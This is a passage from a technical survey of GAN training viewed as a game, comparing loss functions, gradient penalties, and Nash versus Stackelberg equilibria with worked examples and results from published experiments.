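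The original loss gives the generator only a small gradient when the discriminator is confident that its samples are fake. Let C(s) be the discriminator's raw score for a sample s, which a sigmoid turns into D(s), the estimated probability that s is real. The slope of the generator's loss with respect to a fake's score has size D, so it is only 0.01 if the discriminator gives the fake a 1% chance of being real. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator minimise -E[log D(G(z))] instead, which gives a slope of size 1 - D, or 0.99 for the same fake. *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) calls the original loss saturating and the alternative non-saturating.

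The non-saturating game is general-sum, and the sum of its costs contains a term that depends on both networks. The saturating and non-saturating generator losses can rank the generator's options differently. Suppose the discriminator is fixed and the generator can produce either two fakes with D = 0.5 each, or one with D = 0.9 and one with D = 0.05. The non-saturating loss is lower for the first pair, while the saturating loss is lower for the second.

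| Generator's cost | Two fakes at 0.5 | One at 0.9, one at 0.05 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating, average of log(1 - D) | -0.69 | -1.18 | Uneven pair |
| Non-saturating, average of -log D | 0.69 | 1.55 | Even pair |

A generator that could place each fake independently would make the same choice under both losses, because both fall as D rises. A real network has to trade some fakes off against others, so its best responses under the two losses can differ.

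The two losses agree at the ideal solution, where the fakes match the real data and D is 1/2 everywhere, because D and 1 - D are then equal. The change also does not alter the solution to the idealised leader's problem. When the discriminator responds optimally, the non-saturating generator's loss is the average over fakes of log(1 + p_g/p_data), which is smallest when the two distributions are equal, by Jensen's inequality.

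### Penalties on the discriminator

The simplest regulariser adds (η/2)|y|² to the discriminator's cost. If the game was zero-sum, the costs now sum to this penalty, which depends only on y. The new game is therefore strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game with objective V - (η/2)|y|² rather than V.

Gradient penalties limit how steeply the discriminator's score changes as the sample changes. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied two simple versions:

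- R1 = (γ/2) E[|∇C(s)|²], averaged over real samples;
- R2 = (γ/2) E[|∇C(G(z))|²], averaged over fakes.

Both penalties enter only the discriminator's cost. R1 does not depend on the generator, so it affects the game's classification in the same way as a weight penalty. R2 depends on the generator, which determines where the fake samples lie. With R2, the two costs sum to a term that depends jointly on x and y, so the game is not, in general, strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. Developers could make the game zero-sum again by having the generator minimise V - R2, but the generator could then lower its cost by placing fake samples where the discriminator is steep.

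The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) removes the logarithms from the objective. The discriminator maximises E[C(s)] - E[C(G(z))] and the generator minimises it, so the game is zero-sum. A fixed limit on the slope of C keeps the scores from growing without bound. A popular variant, WGAN-GP, replaces this limit with a penalty of (γ/2)(|∇C| - g₀)², where g₀ is a target slope, usually 1. The penalty is applied at random points on lines between real and generated samples. These points depend on the generator, but only the discriminator's loss includes the penalty, so the game is again general-sum, with no guarantee that it is equivalent to a zero-sum game.

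### Relativistic losses

Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed comparing real and fake samples in pairs. Let u = C(s) - C(G(z)) be the real sample's score minus the fake's. The discriminator minimises E[log(1 + e^(-u))], and the generator minimises E[log(1 + e^u)]. Both losses depend on both networks, and they don't sum to zero, so the game is general-sum.

The game becomes zero-sum if the generator instead maximises the discriminator's cost, as in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025). The slope of the generator's cost in u then approaches zero when the discriminator separates real from generated samples well, as in the original GAN. Using -u and u as the two costs also gives a zero-sum game, with the WGAN objective.

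The table classifies each change on its own. Its entries for the penalties apply when the game was zero-sum before the penalty was added and only the discriminator's gradient includes the penalty.

| Objective | Type of game | Same Nash equilibria as a zero-sum game? |
|---|---|---|
| Original (saturating) loss | Zero-sum | Yes |
| Non-saturating loss | General-sum | Not in general |
| Weight penalty | General-sum | Yes, with the penalty in the shared objective |
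| R1 | General-sum | Yes, with the penalty in the shared objective |
| R2 | General-sum | Not in general |
| WGAN-GP | General-sum | Not in general |
| Relativistic, saturating | Zero-sum | Yes |
| Relativistic, non-saturating | General-sum | Not in general |

Developers often combine a modified loss with regularisation. For example, a GAN that uses R1 with a non-saturating loss is not guaranteed to be equivalent to a zero-sum game, because the sum of the two players' losses already contains a term that depends jointly on their parameters, x and y.

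### A penalty in one cost only

The covariance GAN of Fiez and colleagues is simple enough to calculate what a penalty does. In one dimension, suppose the real samples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The generator multiplies standard normal noise by v, so its samples have variance v². The discriminator's score is w times the square of the sample. The difference between the average scores is

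f = w(1 - v²).

The generator minimises f, and the discriminator minimises -f + (η/2)w². At the solution v = 1, w = 0, the variances match and the discriminator gives every sample the same score. (The solution with v = -1 produces the same distribution.)

Under gradient play with equal learning rates, v changes at the rate 2vw and w at the rate 1 - v² - ηw. At the solution, the Jacobian has rows (0, 2) and (-2, -η). Without the penalty, the eigenvalues are ±2i, so the players circle the solution, as they do when f = xy. With η = 0.2, the eigenvalues are about -0.1 ± 2i, so the players spiral inward, getting about 27% closer to the solution with each circuit.

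The Stackelberg dynamics use the discriminator's reply, w = (1 - v²)/η. The leader's total derivative is

-2vw - (2v/η)(1 - v²).

The Jacobian now has rows (-20, 2) and (-2, -0.2), and its eigenvalues are about -19.8 and -0.40. Both are real, so the players stop circling. Without the penalty, this method would be undefined because the discriminator's cost function would have no curvature in w.

After the discriminator replies, the generator's loss is (1 - v²)²/η, which has a curvature of 40 at the solution. A shared penalty would halve both the loss and its curvature, which changes the Stackelberg dynamics but not gradient play. The next table gives the number of steps each method needs to shrink a small error a thousandfold, with equal learning rates and the best fixed step size for that method.

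| Method | Eigenvalues | Largest stable step size | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient play, no penalty | ±2i | None | Never converges |
| Gradient play, η = 0.2 | -0.1 ± 2i | 0.05 | About 5,500 |
| Stackelberg dynamics, penalty in the discriminator's cost only | -19.8 and -0.40 | 0.10 | About 170 |
| Stackelberg dynamics, shared penalty | -20 and -0.2 | 0.10 | About 345 |

Whether the eigenvalues are real depends on the size of the penalty. With η = 1.8, the Stackelberg dynamics have eigenvalues of about -2 ± 2i, so the players circle again, although the circling dies out quickly.

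### The experiment in 3, 9 and 25 dimensions

Fiez and colleagues ran the full version of this game with 3-, 9- and 25-dimensional samples. The generator multiplies noise by a matrix V, and the discriminator has a weight matrix W. The aim is for VVᵀ to equal the true covariance matrix Σ and for W to be zero. They set the penalty η to one fifth of the dimension, which gives 0.6, 1.8 and 5.

In the 2019 version, both learning rates started at 0.015, and the leader's then shrank faster. In 2020, Fiez and colleagues instead set the leader's rate to 0.015 and the follower's to 0.03. They measured the generator's error by the size of Σ - VVᵀ. They measured the discriminator's error by the size of the symmetric part of W, the only part that affects its scores. In all three dimensions, the Stackelberg dynamics converged in fewer iterations than gradient play, which visibly cycled.

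This supports the local calculation, but the test favours the Stackelberg method because the discriminator's Hessian is η times the identity matrix, so inverting it only means dividing by η. In a deep network, this step would require the most computation, and a comparison by number of iterations would not account for it. The penalty also makes gradient play converge locally here if the steps are small enough, so the Stackelberg method's advantage near the solution is speed.

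The solutions in this experiment are not differential Stackelberg equilibria. Rotating the noise before V acts on it does not change the distribution of the samples, so a surface of matrices V gives the same covariance. If Σ is invertible, the leader's cost is flat in 3 directions in the smallest game, 36 in the middle one and 300 in the largest. The error measure does not change along these directions, so it can reach zero wherever on the surface the players end up.

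### Why an unregularised GAN can circle its solution

The covariance game needed the penalty because the discriminator's cost had no curvature of its own. Mescheder and colleagues argue that GANs trained on images often have a similar problem, which they illustrate with the Dirac-GAN. In this model, every real sample is 0, the generator always outputs the number x, and the discriminator gives a sample s the score ys. At the solution, both x and y are 0.

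Training without a penalty goes as follows:

1. The generator starts to the right of 0. The discriminator makes y negative so that the fake gets a low score.
2. This slope pushes the generator left, towards 0. Until it arrives, the discriminator keeps making the slope steeper.
3. When the generator reaches 0, the slope is at its steepest and pushes the generator past the target.
4. The discriminator has to reverse its slope, and the same thing happens on the other side.

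Under the original loss, the Jacobian at the solution has eigenvalues ±i/2, and Mescheder and colleagues prove that x² + y² stays constant along the flow. If the players take simultaneous steps of a fixed size, they move away from the solution. When the players took turns, Mescheder and colleagues saw stable cycles.

A faster discriminator did not help in their tests. When x is not 0, the discriminator has no best reply, because it can always improve by making its slope steeper. When x is 0, every slope gives the same value of V, so the discriminator's Hessian is zero. The solution is therefore a local Nash equilibrium but not a strict local min-max equilibrium, so the theorems on fast followers do not apply.

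The non-saturating loss leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, but the flow now drifts slowly inwards, and its distance to the solution at time t shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. Simultaneous steps of a fixed size still fail to converge locally.

Real images cause a similar problem because they fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. Even if the generator produces exactly the right distribution, the unregularised loss does not make the discriminator flat in directions that lead away from that part. Any remaining slope then pushes the generator off it. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved that, under some further assumptions, training converges locally without a penalty when the distributions are spread smoothly over the whole space. Mescheder and colleagues' example shows that this condition on the distributions matters.

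### How a slope penalty restores convergence

In the Dirac-GAN, R1 and R2 are both (γ/2)y², because the discriminator has the same slope everywhere. With either penalty, the eigenvalues at the solution are

-γ/2 ± ½√(γ² - 1).

The eigenvalues have negative real parts for every positive γ, so gradient play converges locally if the steps are small enough. At γ = 0.1, the players still circle, with eigenvalues of about -0.05 ± 0.5i. At γ = 1, the circling stops and both eigenvalues are -0.5. A much stronger penalty slows training again. At γ = 10, one eigenvalue is only about -0.025, because the discriminator stays so flat that it gives the generator little gradient.

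The penalty also turns the solution into a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. It gives the discriminator's loss curvature γ, and the discriminator's best reply near the solution is about -x/(2γ). Given this reply, the generator's loss has curvature 1/(2γ), or 1/(4γ) if the penalty also enters the generator's loss.

Training can converge even if the game stays zero-sum. Instance noise, another way to stabilise training, adds random noise to real and fake samples. The two networks still use the same objective, so the game remains zero-sum, and the Dirac-GAN converges locally. Both remedies work because they push the discriminator's slope towards zero once the fakes match the real samples.

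Mescheder and colleagues extend the argument to larger networks. At an ideal solution, the discriminator is flat near the real data, so the generator's cost has no curvature in its own weights. Leaving aside redundant weights, the Jacobian has rows

(0, -Bᵀ) and (B, -Q),

where B describes how the networks affect each other and Q is the curvature of the discriminator's cost, including the penalty. If Q is positive definite, any motion that involves the discriminator loses energy. A lasting cycle would have to involve the generator alone. This is impossible if the discriminator can detect every change in the generator's distribution, because each such change sets the discriminator moving too. All the eigenvalues then have negative real parts.

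Mescheder and colleagues' proof holds even when many weight settings produce the same ideal generator or discriminator. They treat these settings as one surface and prove convergence to that surface rather than to a single point. Their theorem covers R1, R2 and mixtures of the two, with simultaneous or alternating steps.

Mescheder and colleagues' convergence guarantee requires that the generator can reproduce the real distribution exactly. If it can't, the discriminator may need a non-zero gradient to distinguish real samples from fakes even at an equilibrium, and penalising that gradient can then move the equilibrium as well as stabilise it. They left this case, and the effect of estimating gradients from finite samples, to future work.

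Their experiments were consistent with the theorem. On four two-dimensional distributions, with six network architectures, R1 and R2 did slightly better than WGAN-GP or training without a penalty. The difference was larger on images, where unregularised training quickly led to mode collapse, but R1 allowed stable training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024 × 1024 resolution.

### A penalty with the wrong target

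WGAN-GP also penalises the slope, but its target is g₀ instead of zero. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator maximises

-xy - (γ/2)(|y| - g₀)².

At x = 0, the discriminator's best slopes are y = g₀ and y = -g₀, and either one pushes the generator away from the correct answer. The generator would stay in place only if y were 0, but that is worse for the discriminator than any nearby slope. The game therefore has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, not even a local one. Mescheder and colleagues prove that WGAN-GP with fixed learning rates and a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step does not converge to x = 0, y = 0.

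The game still has a global leader-follower solution. When the discriminator replies optimally, the generator's loss is g₀|x| + x²/γ, which is smallest at x = 0. But as x passes through 0, the discriminator's best slope jumps from one sign to the other, and a discriminator that learns by small steps cannot follow the jump. The jump is also why the solution is not a local equilibrium. Mescheder and colleagues suggest that keeping the discriminator exactly optimal, or using two timescales, might make WGAN-GP converge. They also acknowledge that other researchers had used WGAN-GP successfully, which their analysis of a single simple model does not explain.

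### R3GAN

Huang and colleagues combined a relativistic loss with R1 and R2 in R3GAN. They chose the relativistic loss to prevent mode collapse. With the standard loss, a generator can do well by moving all its fakes just across a single boundary between real and fake. The relativistic loss compares each fake with a real sample, which in effect keeps a boundary near every real sample. Huang and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues' result that the standard loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind and the relativistic loss has none.

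Gradient play can still fail to converge when the landscape is better. In the Dirac-GAN, the relativistic objective differs from the original only by a constant, so the players circle the solution in the same way. Huang and colleagues prove that adding R1 or R2 again gives local convergence, under assumptions close to those of Mescheder and colleagues.

They then tested four combinations on StackedMNIST, a dataset whose images each combine three handwritten digits, so there are 1,000 equally common kinds of image. The KL divergence in the table measures how unevenly the generator covers these kinds, and is zero when coverage is perfectly even.

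| Loss and penalties | Kinds of image produced | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Standard, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic, R1 only | Training diverged | – |
| Standard, R1 only | Training diverged | – |

R1 alone is enough for the local theorem, but it failed in this test, and changing γ to values between 0.1 and 100 did not stabilise the relativistic version. Huang and colleagues explain that early in training the networks are far from the solution, where a powerful discriminator can be flat around the real samples but extremely steep around the fakes. The slope on fakes did explode when training diverged. R2, the penalty that breaks strategic equivalence with a zero-sum game, limits this slope directly, and adding it made training work in this test.

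R1 alone is sometimes enough for stable training, as when Huang and colleagues used it to train a stripped-down version of StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator, on photographs of faces. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features of generated and real images and is lower for better models. Switching to the new loss improved the FID only from 12.46 to 11.65. Modernising the networks then lowered it to 7.05, compared with 7.52 for the full StyleGAN2 under similar conditions. The new loss therefore directly accounts for only a small part of the improvement, although Huang and colleagues argue that its stability made the new architecture possible.

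With longer training and tuned settings, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on faces at 256 × 256, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 × 64, it scored 2.09 in one step, while EDM, a diffusion model that builds each image gradually, scored 2.23 in 79 steps. Huang and colleagues did not test it on higher-resolution ImageNet or on large-scale generation from text.

*Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) applies the recipe beyond images, using a relativistic GAN with both penalties as a baseline for a model conditioned on states and actions. It reduces the penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.005 during training.

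### Adversarial losses in one-step image and video generators

Diffusion models have replaced GANs for most large-scale image and video generation, but they are slow because they need many steps per sample. Adversarial losses are now used to reduce this to a single step. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) start from a diffusion model already trained to generate images and videos from text. They first train a copy to imitate its output in one step, which gives blurry results. They then use this copy as the generator in a GAN and build the discriminator from a second copy of the original model. Each network has about 8 billion parameters.

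Lin and colleagues use a non-saturating loss and add an approximation of R1 to the discriminator's loss. Computing R1 exactly requires differentiating a gradient, which common software for training large transformers did not support. They instead add a little noise to each real sample and penalise the squared change in the discriminator's score C. For small noise, the average penalty is approximately the noise variance times |∇C|², so it penalises the same slope as R1. The approximation still depends only on the discriminator, but the non-saturating loss makes the game general-sum, with no guarantee that it is equivalent to a zero-sum game.

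Lin and colleagues found the penalty critical for preventing training from collapsing. The finished model generates two seconds of video at 1280 × 720 in one step, but its videos have less coherent structure and follow the text less closely than those the original model makes in 25 steps. *SeedVR2* (2025) uses a similar pair of networks to restore low-quality video in one step, and modifies the loss further to stabilise training.

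These results do not show that the networks reach an equilibrium. In the image stage, both networks had the same learning rate, and Lin and colleagues kept the generator as it was after 350 updates, before its quality began to decline. The video stage lasted only 300 updates. A penalty can therefore help by keeping training stable long enough to produce a good generator, even if the networks would not have converged with more training.

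## Do trained GANs settle at such equilibria?

A GAN can produce good images without being at an equilibrium, so researchers have to measure the slopes and curvatures of both losses at the end of training to tell whether it has reached one. Several groups did this in 2019 and 2020, with networks far smaller than those in current image and video generators.

### Curvature at the end of training

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained GANs with the non-saturating loss and with WGAN-GP. The training data were numbers drawn from a mixture of two normal distributions, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the small colour photographs of CIFAR10. For each GAN they took the weights that had performed best during training and checked that the gradients there were small. They then computed only the eigenvalues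 of largest magnitude for each network's Hessian and for the Jacobian of the joint dynamics, because the full matrices are usually too large to store.

In every case, the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss. It could have lowered this loss with the discriminator held fixed, so none of the GANs was at a local Nash equilibrium. Yet the generators performed well, and most of the points appeared stable based on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian.

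A point can be stable in this way because the discriminator reacts to the generator. Berard and colleagues compare the generator to a ball on a saddle that rotates fast enough to stop the ball from rolling off. In their example, the generator controls two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and its loss is (θ₂ - 1)² - ½(θ₁ - 1)² when the discriminator's only weight is 0. The generator can lower its loss by moving θ₁ away from 1. The discriminator then changes its weight, which rotates the saddle until moving in the same direction raises the generator's loss.

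The players also circled, as simple models such as the Dirac-GAN predict. To detect this, Berard and colleagues followed a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones and measured the angle between this line and the joint gradient. Without rotation, the cosine of the angle would only switch sign at the end point. Rotation adds a bump near the end point, and this bump appeared for both objectives on all three datasets. With the non-saturating loss, the eigenvalues lay close to the imaginary axis, so the players circled with little pull inwards. With WGAN-GP, the eigenvalues lay further to the stable side, and the discriminator's loss curved much less sharply. Both differences fit the idea that a slope penalty damps the rotation.

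A GAN that fails the Nash test may still be at a local leader-follower (Stackelberg) equilibrium, which allows the leader's own Hessian, but not the follower's, to have directions of downward curvature. In the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR10, the discriminator, like the generator, was at a saddle point, so that GAN was not at a local Stackelberg equilibrium with the generator leading. The other GANs could have been at one, but Berard and colleagues tested only for Nash equilibria.

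### Leader-follower equilibria in small GANs

Fiez and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect such equilibria. In a zero-sum game with one variable per player, any stable point of gradient play with equal learning rates is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower's own cost curves upward there, because the Schur complement is then positive. This is not guaranteed with more variables, but they rarely found exceptions among randomly generated matrices.

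They then trained two small GANs, each once with gradient play and once with the Stackelberg dynamics, and computed the six smallest and six largest eigenvalues of each of the two Hessians and of the Schur complement. The generators had two hidden layers and the discriminators one, with 32 units in each layer.

In the first experiment, the real data formed four clusters in the plane, each with a variance of 0.15 and a centre 1.5 from the origin. Both networks used the saturating loss, so the game was equivalent to a zero-sum one. After 40,000 batches, both methods had produced a distribution close to the real one. The leader's Hessian had eigenvalues of both signs, most near zero. The follower's Hessian (for its own cost) and the Schur complement were positive definite. Fiez and colleagues concluded that both methods had reached a Stackelberg equilibrium that was not a Nash equilibrium.

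The second experiment used eight clusters and the non-saturating loss. Gradient play cycled and performed poorly until the learning rates had shrunk enough to stabilise it, whereas the Stackelberg dynamics quickly came close to the real distribution. After 60,000 iterations, both players' Hessians appeared positive definite under gradient play, which suggested a Nash equilibrium. Under the Stackelberg dynamics, the follower's Hessian and the Schur complement again appeared positive definite, but the leader's Hessian did not.

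This was an easy test of whether a GAN covers every cluster, because the eight clusters blurred into a ring. Their centres lay on a circle of radius 1, with neighbouring centres about 0.77 apart, and each cluster had a variance of 0.3, which is a standard deviation of about 0.55.

Fiez and colleagues also trained a larger GAN on MNIST with the Stackelberg dynamics, and it generated realistic digits after 2,900 batches. The method can therefore work for networks with millions of weights, but realistic digits do not show what kind of point the networks reached.

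### What a few eigenvalues can establish

One clearly negative eigenvalue rules out a local minimum. Because the curvature changes gradually as the weights change, a large negative eigenvalue also makes a minimum very close by unlikely. Confirming a strict minimum is harder, because every eigenvalue has to be positive. The eigenvalues of largest magnitude aren't enough, since they may not include a small negative one. The six smallest eigenvalues are enough if their signs are reliable.

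The signs of eigenvalues near zero are not very reliable. Training on random batches keeps the weights moving around a stationary point, and estimating the Hessian from a sample of data adds error. In the four-cluster experiment, the leader's eigenvalues were nearly zero, as one would expect if the generator was almost perfect and the discriminator almost flat. An exactly perfect generator facing a flat discriminator is at a Nash equilibrium. The small negative eigenvalues could therefore mean that the networks had settled at a different kind of equilibrium, or only that they had stopped slightly short of the Nash equilibrium.

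The networks in the eight-cluster experiment also had redundant weights, because rescaling a unit's weights did not change the output. At an exact stationary point of an unpenalised loss, the follower could therefore be at a local minimum, but usually not a strict one.

The eight-cluster result has another problem, because the non-saturating game is general-sum and the Schur complement test assumes a zero-sum game. With one variable per player, the curvature the leader faces after the reply y = r(x) is

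D_xx f1 + 2 D_xy f1 r' + D_yy f1 (r')² + D_y f1 r''.

The Schur complement of the game's Jacobian, D_xx f1 + D_xy f1 r', is only part of the leader's curvature, the second derivative of f1(x, r(x)). The remaining terms cancel in a zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game they can make the curvature's sign differ from the Schur complement's. For idealised players who choose densities and scores directly, the curvature at a perfect generator is one and a half times the Schur complement, and both are positive. Real networks need not follow this pattern. A full test of the eight-cluster result would use the leader's total derivative and the second derivative of f1(x, r(x)).

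### GANs with no local Nash equilibrium

Some GANs cannot settle at a Nash equilibrium because they do not have one. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves this for several common objectives. If the generator can reproduce the real distribution exactly, a Nash equilibrium exists in which the discriminator gives every sample the same score. But in practice, generators usually can't reproduce the training data exactly, partly because developers limit their weights to keep training stable.

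In one of their examples, the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ above 1. The generator outputs wz + u, where z is standard normal noise and w is at most 1 in size, so its samples are always too narrowly spread. Suppose σ = 2 and the generator does the best it can, with w = 1 and u = 0. The best discriminator under the original loss is then

D(s) = q / (1 + q), where q = ½ exp(3s²/8).

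The discriminator gives a sample at 0 a probability of about 0.33 of being real, compared with 0.69 at 2 and 0.94 at 3, because samples far from the centre are more likely to be real. If this discriminator stayed fixed, the generator would gain by shifting all its samples to one side, even slightly. The best generator is therefore not part of a Nash equilibrium. If the discriminator can respond, it learns to reject the shifted samples, and the generator does best by staying centred.

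Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that in this setting the original GAN, GANs with a broad family of related losses, and the one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN have no Nash equilibrium. A Wasserstein version based on squared transport distance, with a quadratic discriminator, does not even have a local one. If the generator's samples are instead always too widely spread, the two Wasserstein versions do have a Nash equilibrium, because the discriminator then gives higher scores near the centre, where the generator's samples are already as concentrated as they can be.

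They also trained three kinds of GAN on MNIST and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps: a Wasserstein GAN with limits on the discriminator's weights, WGAN-GP, and a GAN with spectral normalisation, which limits how steep each layer can be. Then they froze the discriminator and trained only the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six cases, the generator's loss immediately began to fall rapidly, and the images lost their quality. At a local Nash equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered its loss this way. The test does not rule out a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the generator may be able to improve against a fixed discriminator but not against one that responds.

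*Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hsieh, Liu and Cevher, 2018) proposes letting the players randomise by searching over probability distributions on network weights, because a Nash equilibrium with a single setting of each player's weights might not exist.

### Proximal equilibria

Farnia and Ozdaglar instead let the discriminator respond, at a cost that grows with the size of its response. In the notation for zero-sum games, they replace f by

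f_λ(x, y) = max over y′ of [ f(x, y′) - (λ/2)|y′ - y|² ].

A λ-proximal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game. When λ is zero, the discriminator can respond freely, and the proximal equilibria are the global min-max solutions. As λ goes to infinity, the penalty rules out any response, which leaves only the Nash equilibria. Every λ-proximal equilibrium is also a proximal equilibrium for any smaller λ, so a solution that remains an equilibrium at a larger λ is closer to being a Nash equilibrium.

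The earlier game f = -x² + 5xy - y² shows how this works. With y = 0, the leader faces

f_λ(x, 0) = (25/(4 + 2λ) - 1)x².

This is never negative when λ is at most 10.5, so the origin is a proximal equilibrium for those values. When λ is larger, the penalty keeps the follower's response too small to stop the leader from gaining.

For GANs, Farnia and Ozdaglar measure the distance between two discriminators by how much their slopes differ on real data. They prove that the best generator belongs to a proximal equilibrium in two kinds of Wasserstein GAN, under conditions that include convexity of a set of functions derived from the optimal discriminators. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021), which builds on the idea, describes proximal equilibria as guaranteed to exist, but a game without a Nash equilibrium can also lack proximal equilibria when λ is large.

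The frozen-discriminator test was repeated with λ = 0.1 to check whether the trained GANs were near a proximal equilibrium. At each generator step, a copy of the discriminator started from the frozen weights and took 50 optimisation steps in response. In the GAN with spectral normalisation, the loss now changed little and the images kept their quality. The other two GANs gave similar results. This supports a leader-follower interpretation of the trained networks, but the test covered only one value of λ, and 50 steps only approximate the discriminator's best response.

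They also used f_λ as a training objective. The inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the generated images confidently and the images cover many classes, rose in all four comparisons on CIFAR10. The largest increase was from 2.52 to 4.23, for a Wasserstein GAN that had trained badly before. The other increases were between 0.4 and 0.6. The new method used 20 discriminator steps for each generator step, compared with 5 in their standard training, so some of the gain may come from the extra steps.

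### Unrolled GANs and faster discriminators

Earlier work had already tried to make the generator anticipate the discriminator. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Metz, Poole and colleagues compute K future learning steps of the discriminator and let the generator minimise f(x, y_K), where y_K is the discriminator after those steps. Since y_K depends on x, the gradient has two parts:

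f_x(x, y_K) + (dy_K/dx)ᵀ f_y(x, y_K).

Training the discriminator for K extra steps before each generator step would supply only the first part. The second part accounts for how the discriminator would react to a change in x, which discourages mode collapse. When K is zero, the second part is zero and the method is ordinary GAN training. As K grows, the discriminator approaches a local best reply, where f_y is zero, so the second part goes to zero again.

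Anticipating even one step of the follower's response can change the leader's incentives. Suppose the leader chooses x to minimize f = -x² + 5xy - y², and the follower chooses y to maximize it. If the follower starts at y = 0 and takes one gradient step with learning rate η, it reaches y = 5ηx. Then f equals (25η - 25η² - 1)x², so the leader no longer gains from a small move away from x = 0 once η is above about 0.042.

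Metz and colleagues tested the method on eight clusters arranged in a ring. An ordinary GAN produced one cluster at a time and kept moving around the ring, while a GAN with ten unrolling steps soon covered all eight. They also trained GANs on images like those in StackedMNIST, which have 1,000 possible combinations of digits. The table shows the average number of combinations the generator produced when the discriminator was a quarter or half its size.

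| Unrolling steps | Quarter-size discriminator | Half-size discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 628 |
| 1 | 65 | 524 |
| 5 | 236 | 732 |
| 10 | 327 | 817 |

Larger networks covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling, so the method helped most when the discriminator was weak. On CIFAR10, unrolling made no obvious difference to image quality, but it let the generators reproduce more of the training images. When Metz and colleagues searched each generator's outputs for the closest match to a training image, the GAN with ten unrolling steps gave the best match for 61% of the images and the ordinary GAN for less than 1%. The computation per training step grows in proportion to K.

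Fiez and colleagues take these results as evidence that Stackelberg equilibria can be good enough for GANs. They argue that unrolled GANs converge only to such equilibria, but they assume that the number of unrolling steps, K, grows without limit, while the experiments used at most 20. Greater diversity also does not show that the weights had settled, because unrolling could have increased diversity just by preventing the cycling that causes mode collapse.

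Raising the timescale ratio τ brings the discriminator closer to its best reply with less computation. Fiez and Ratliff trained GANs with gradient penalties on CIFAR10 and CelebA and found that the ratio had a large effect on performance. Tuning it together with the strength of the penalty and the averaging of the generator's weights significantly improved the Fréchet inception distance. They also found a trade-off between the ratio and the penalty, so the best value of one depended on the other.

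These image results do not directly confirm the theorem that a fast enough follower makes every strict equilibrium stable. Fiez and Ratliff also prove that if the generator can match the real data and the discriminator has a gradient penalty, the solution is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium and is stable at every positive ratio τ. The ratio then affects how fast training converges but not whether it converges locally. If the generator can't match the data, this result does not apply, and a minimum ratio may matter again.

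### The case for training dynamics

Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019) argue in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* that the solution of the min-max problem cannot explain why GAN images look realistic. A sufficiently flexible discriminator can separate any finite set of real images from the fakes, so the value after its best reply doesn't measure how good the fakes look. Limiting the discriminator's slope solves this, but it requires a measure of distance between images. The usual measure compares pixels, which matches human judgement poorly. For example, warping a photograph very slightly can change many pixels even though the picture looks the same.

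They propose that GANs produce realistic images because both networks are trained at once. Joint training can stabilise points that would not be stable if only one network were learning, an effect they call "implicit competitive regularization". They suggest that the discriminator learns to detect visually obvious flaws faster than subtle ones. Joint training would then favour generators whose remaining flaws the discriminator learns slowly, which would be those that produce the most realistic images.

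Their main test reverses the roles in the frozen-discriminator experiment. They trained a GAN on MNIST until it produced good images, then froze the generator and kept training the discriminator. The discriminator's loss quickly fell close to zero, although it had stayed roughly constant while both networks were learning. So the discriminator had not been at a local optimum, which both local Nash and local min-max equilibria require. The improved discriminator was also fragile, as its loss rose sharply within a few steps once the generator resumed training.

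To test the link with image quality, Schäfer and colleagues stopped several CIFAR10 GANs at different stages and trained a new discriminator against each generator. All the new discriminators eventually became almost perfect, but they learned more slowly against generators with higher inception scores. This fits the hypothesis but does not show that slow learning made those generators good.

They also tried competitive gradient descent, in which both players choose each step as the Nash equilibrium of a simple local approximation of the game. On CIFAR10, this method with the Wasserstein loss and no regularisation achieved the highest inception score of all the combinations they tested. This result is hard to explain with a min-max solution, because a discriminator with no limit on its slope can raise its objective without bound as long as it can detect any difference between real and fake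 images. Each step took more computation than a step of standard training, and a Wasserstein GAN with spectral normalisation trained considerably faster.

Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) had argued more narrowly in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* that training does not have to reduce a measure of distance between the real and generated distributions at each step, though they accepted a Nash equilibrium as its goal. In one experiment, the real and generated distributions lay on two parallel lines. Distributions that do not overlap have the same Jensen-Shannon divergence however far apart they are, so minimising this divergence gives the generator no direction to move in. A non-saturating GAN nevertheless moved the generated line onto the real one.

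Their experiments also suggest that a discriminator closer to its best reply is not always better. Without a gradient penalty, non-saturating GANs did worse with 100 discriminator steps per generator step than with 1, 5 or 10. Gradient penalties reduced this problem and made the non-saturating GAN less sensitive to its settings, even though one of these penalties was derived for a different loss.

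### How much the equilibrium account can still explain

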